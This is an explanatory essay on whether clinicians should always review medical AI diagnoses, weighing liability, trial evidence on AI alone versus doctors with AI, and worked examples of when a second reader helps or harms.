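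For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewers narrow, clearly defined tasks, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants the FDA to have makers test how their software performs with minimal supervision, which the IDx-DR trial already came close to doing. He also wants experts to audit random samples once the software is in use.

In a scenario described by Giorgetti and colleagues, a hospital buys software that outperforms doctors, asks its doctors only to validate the results, and gives them more patients because validation is quick. The doctors have time only to agree, but they remain responsible for the decisions. They become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belongs partly to the hospital and the software's maker.

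In the skin cancer example, a reviewer who catches one of the AI's three missed cancers still approves the other two. In both of those cases, a named doctor has wrongly agreed that the mole was harmless, and the hospital and the AI's maker can blame that doctor.

The reply to this criticism is that someone must answer to the patient. A woman whose melanoma was missed may want an explanation and an apology as well as money, and a company's statement about average sensitivity does little to provide either. Giorgetti and colleagues also defend human oversight because it protects the decisions that doctor and patient make together, including the role of the patient's preferences, which software may overlook. If no clinician is responsible, the patient may have to pursue a software company with far more technical knowledge and money than she has.

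This is a good argument for making someone responsible, but that person need not have reviewed the case. A law could make the hospital liable for every missed cancer that a competent dermatologist would have caught, whether or not one had reviewed the case, and let the hospital recover part of the cost from the software's maker. The patient would then have one clear defendant and wouldn't need to prove a defect in the software. The hospital would also have a financial reason to pay for a second read where it prevents enough harm, and to give the reviewer enough time to do it properly.

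## The argument over whether a clinician must always review

In 2026, doctors and ethicists argued in medical journals over whether a clinician should have to review an AI's results. Some want the AI to be used alone wherever it does better without a doctor. Others think review is a poor safeguard and want the organisations that make and buy the software to answer for its mistakes. Defenders of review reply that medicine involves more than getting the diagnosis right.

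### Taking the doctor out of the loop

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make the boldest case against review. They start from the premise that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI keeps improving while doctors who rely on it lose skill. They then argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor who checks the AI's work is likely to make the results worse.

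The last premise matters most, because a doctor with a very good adviser might be expected to do at least as well as the adviser. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the essay's two explanations for why doctors might not. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies of it and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, and the essay's example is colonoscopy, where the evidence is still weak.

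According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still do best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. Their essay therefore doesn't support leaving mammograms without a radiologist's review today, though its reasoning would apply to them if the software became clearly better than radiologists.

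Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Review as a weak safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, also think that reviewers often fail, but they don't conclude that the software should work unsupervised. They argue that mandatory review rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. In their example, an endocrinologist finds it easier to order a needless biopsy of a flagged thyroid nodule than to justify leaving it alone.

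They also point out that "healthcare AI" covers very different products. Regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device, but many hospitals build their own risk scores for emergency departments and many family doctors use general-purpose chatbots, often with no regulator involved. In those settings, the clinician may be the only check on the software, so failures in her review matter most.

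In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call human review "symbolic reassurance". Like the BMJ group, they say clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the software's results. They add that some harms are invisible to any single reviewer. For instance, an AI might do worse for older black women without this showing in its average results for women or for black patients. Even a careful doctor who checks one case at a time is very unlikely to notice such a pattern.

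One set of proposals would treat the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, give affected communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. The second proposal would work only if hospitals gave those communities results broken down by patient group, and hardly any results exist for skin cancer in dark skin.

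Some kinds of review are more than "symbolic." The NHS's second readers overturned DERM's decision in more than a third of the cases it had cleared. The viewpoint's criticism fits poorer countries better, where clinicians may have extremely large numbers of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that rules that assume a reviewer is always available are unrealistic there and may increase risk.

Emanuel's JAMA essay describes reviewers who overrule the AI too often, while the Lancet viewpoint describes reviewers who approve too much. Experiments have found both problems, with distrustful readers in Strasbourg and overly trusting ones in Nottingham. A doctor who approves everything wastes her time and gives false comfort, but she can't make the AI's answers worse, whereas a doctor who overrules it can.

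### What the defenders of review want to keep

The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion of the essay published in its own journal. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that doctors have to stay in the loop and doubts that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine.

In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they argue that choosing what to do next means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and this has no single correct answer. Patients often have several illnesses, or want something different from what clinical trials measure, so someone has to depart from the guideline and take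 responsibility for the result.

This is a strong argument for involving a doctor in treatment, but a weaker one for a second read. An 88-year-old with a slow-growing skin cancer may reasonably prefer to leave it alone, and she should be able to talk that through with someone, but a doctor can have that conversation without having checked the AI's diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician's responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves hundreds of cleared cases without opening the pictures does not meet that condition. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has asked whether it is fair to blame a doctor for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

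Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with Emanuel that AI will become very good at diagnosis, even from messy cases, but objects that the essay neglects the other things doctors do. He compares doctors to hotel doormen, who do much more than open the door. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply that doctors make many deadly mistakes, whereas with doormen, "keeping them around doesn't cause deaths". The comparison is also a weaker argument for keeping a reviewer who does little besides diagnose, such as a dermatologist who reads photographs for patients she never meets.

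Patients' wishes are another reason to keep a clinician involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. But patients' views probably depend on the alternative, since most patients in one of the DERM studies preferred a computer's assessment to a wait of several weeks.

Defenders can also point to unusual cases. Even the JAMA paper cites studies in which doctors alone did as well as AI or better, including one on patients with atypical symptoms, and tests in which chatbots behaved unpredictably. An AI that is better on average may still be worse for some patients, and a reviewer who can identify those patients can help them.

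### AI alone against doctors who use it

The main support for Emanuel's premise is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations, but still better than the people alone.

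One research group in the meta-analysis gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

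The results support the premise, but they don't come mainly from medicine. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, and many participants were students or online workers. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A second reader of cleared moles has a narrower job, and the meta-analysis provides little evidence on how well people do it.

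Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read them. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. It also combines tasks where the AI was stronger with tasks where people were stronger, so it does not directly test Emanuel's premise.

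Three medical trials compared AI alone with doctors who had access to it.

| | Cases | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 | Written cases | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | Written cases | 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Montreal polyp trial, 2024 | Real patients | 76.3% | 70.5% |

AI alone scored higher every time, but in the last two trials the difference could be due to chance. The first trial's figures come from epocrates, which calls its material "real patient cases". *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes the cases as vignettes based on real encounters, so somebody had already picked out the relevant facts for the AI.

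The Montreal trial is the most relevant to diagnostic imaging. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing endoscopist diagnosis of colorectal polyps assisted by artificial intelligence*, randomly assigned 467 patients to two groups. In one, the software alone judged from the video whether each polyp was an adenoma, and in the other, an endoscopist saw the software's answer and then decided. The software alone called about 10 of every 100 adenomas harmless, compared with about 15 for the endoscopists who saw its answer. It called about 42 of every 100 harmless polyps adenomas, compared with about 30 for the endoscopists. These differences could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the endoscopists prevented some false alarms but missed some adenomas that the software would have caught.

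Djinbachian and colleagues concluded that endoscopists may not be needed for this judgement. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* objects that matching a modest comparator doesn't make the software safe enough. Both groups misjudged about a quarter or more of the polyps, which is a reason to keep sending polyps to a laboratory.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in their reply to Wachter, rely most on a study by Zeltzer of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. The patient then saw a doctor who had access to the AI's recommendation, yet the doctors' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. Real visits are better evidence than written cases, but the doctors may not have read what the AI had written. In Google's Boston study, clinicians often had no chance to read the AI's output.

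Better recommendations don't always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it isn't evidence for or against AI alone, but it shows why higher scores aren't enough to settle whether a clinician must always review. One trial in the JAMA essay came closer to measuring patients' health. People with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Adjusting insulin is a much narrower task than diagnosis, though.

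Other recent results are less favourable to AI working alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the study was too small to rule out a large difference either way. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals gave high marks to 85% of explanations of end-of-life care that doctors had revised from an AI's draft, compared with 53% of those the AI wrote alone. Writing is a different task from diagnosis, though, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that combining people and AI worked better for creating something than for making a decision.

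Radiology may not remain an exception for long. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. An AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help didn't make them more accurate on average, because they gave its results too little weight.

Emanuel's premise is therefore plausible for diagnosis from written facts, but few studies have tested it on real patients, and hardly any have tested it for the second read of cleared cases.

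### When a reviewer does more good than harm

Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's view that as the AI improves, a doctor who changes its answer becomes more likely to introduce an error instead of removing one. Whether this is true depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones.

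Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 cases, corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its right answers. These numbers don't come from any study.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 90 | 210 more right answers |
| 2% | 60 | 98 | 38 fewer right answers |

The same reviewer increases the number of right answers with the weaker AI and reduces it with the stronger one. In general, review increases the number of right answers if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of right answers she spoils. With these figures, review helps only when the AI's error rate is above about 3.2%.

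But a better AI may also change how the reviewer behaves. If she comes to trust it and wrongly changes only 0.1% of its right answers, review will still increase the number of right answers until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.3%. But AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, so the share of errors she corrects could fall too. The net effect depends on whether that share falls faster than the share of right answers she spoils.

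In Google's simulated consultations, the supervising doctors' edits made the AI's diagnosis worse more often than they improved it.

Counting answers treats all mistakes as equal, which few patients would accept. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, and the AI that errs in 2% of cases has cleared all 10,000 patients. Each error the reviewer corrects is then a cancer the AI missed, and each right answer she overturns is a false alarm. She catches 60 cancers and sends 98 healthy people for tests. Measured in false alarms, the benefit is 600 and the harm is 98, so she is well worth having, although she seemed to do harm when all mistakes counted equally. She would be worth having even if a missed cancer were only twice as bad as a false alarm.

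The result changes if she can also dismiss cases the AI has flagged. Suppose her 60 corrections consist of 10 missed cancers and 50 false alarms, and her 98 mistakes consist of 20 cancers she wrongly dismisses and 78 healthy people she wrongly refers. If each cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the benefit is 150 and the harm is 278, so giving cancers more weight makes her look worse. This happened in Strasbourg.

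Emanuel's objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to checked clearance, because a doctor who can only turn a clearance into a referral can't cause a cancer to be missed. She can still cause false alarms and use up scarce time. In the NHS example, only about one in 100 of the extra people sent to hospital had a cancer that DERM had missed, so the second read would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were about 100 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital review. Many people would think it is, at least for a melanoma. The time doctors spend on second reads must also be counted, as with the many hours German radiologists spent on mammograms labelled normal.

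A hospital can work out much of this from its own records. If it follows up the cases that the AI cleared and a reviewer then flagged, it can count how many were cancer and how many were harmless. It doesn't need to know how many cancers the AI and the reviewer both missed, although that would show how much a better reviewer could add. Cases that the AI flagged and a reviewer dismissed are harder to check, because a patient who goes home usually has no further test that could show the reviewer was wrong.

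### Reviewing some of the cases

If review helps where the AI often errs and harms where it rarely errs, a clinic could review only the doubtful cases. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for dividing the work between doctors and AI instead of having them do all of it together. In his talk, Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's result only when they are unsure.

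Suppose the AI with a 2% error rate marks 2,000 of the 10,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 150 of its 200 errors. A reviewer who corrected errors and spoiled right answers at the same rates as before would correct 45 errors and spoil about 19 right answers, a net gain of 26. Reviewing all 10,000 cases produced a net loss of 38 and took five times as long. The gain would disappear if she spoiled more than about 2.4% of the right answers among the uncertain cases, which could happen because these cases are harder for her too.

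The AI's confidence score also has to help identify its errors. If the score were no better than chance, the 2,000 reviewed cases would contain only 40 errors, and the reviewer would correct 12 of them while changing about 20 correct results to wrong ones. Even with a useful score, 50 errors remain among the 8,000 unreviewed cases, where the AI's confidence was high. A rare melanoma that looks nothing like those in the training data could easily be among them.

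Developers have designed such a system for prostate scans. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a tool that sends uncertain MRI scans to a radiologist. Staff can also send others, for example when the image quality is poor or the result doesn't seem to match the image. Breast screening already divides cases by the AI's score. In the Swedish trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and under Vara's new certificate it can determine whether anyone reads the mammogram at all.

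Some general evidence supports dividing work between people and AI. In the October 2026 meta-analysis, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such experiments may also differ from the others in other ways, and splitting a task is not quite the same as splitting a set of cases. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers had divided the work in advance.

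*Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests basing the amount of review on how much harm a mistake could do. This can select different cases than a rule of reviewing those where the AI is uncertain. It hardly matters if an AI is unsure which of two mild rashes a patient has, while a confident "benign" for a mole that has doubled in size might need a dermatologist's review. A clinic could use both criteria, but it would have more cases to review.

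*Implementation strategies to optimize diagnostic accuracy of computer-assisted optical polyp diagnosis* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) tested a rule under which the clinic skips laboratory analysis of a polyp only if the doctor and the AI make the same diagnosis. If they disagree, the polyp goes to the laboratory, so neither can overrule the other and the doctor can't replace a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one. The rule works less well when the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes, or where no quick and affordable test can resolve a disagreement.

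Patients could also decide whether a clinician reviews the result. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* says that, where possible, patients should be able to decline AI or have a person review its recommendation, and that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. This would respect the wishes of those who want a doctor without requiring one for everybody. But it would do little to catch missed cancers, because a patient who is told her mole is benign has no particular reason to ask for a review.

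### What a reviewer needs to do the job

All of these proposals still depend on somebody reviewing the remaining cases well. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions that are useful for checking whether a reviewer can do so: knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Duke Health says the three want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage of an AI's use, from buying it to retiring it, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

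Knowledge and time should help a reviewer correct more errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Authority and the ability to intervene determine whether those corrections reach the patient. The doctors who supervised Google's chatbot couldn't phone a patient or order a test, so even a correct suspicion could have come too late.

The conditions would be more useful with numbers. "Time" could mean ten seconds or ten minutes per case, and a hospital has to choose before it decides how many reviewers to employ. It could find out how much time reviewers need by giving them cases with known errors at different speeds and counting how many errors they catch. If it can't afford enough reviewers to give each case that much time, it shouldn't count the review as a safeguard, and should judge the AI by the errors it would make with nobody checking.
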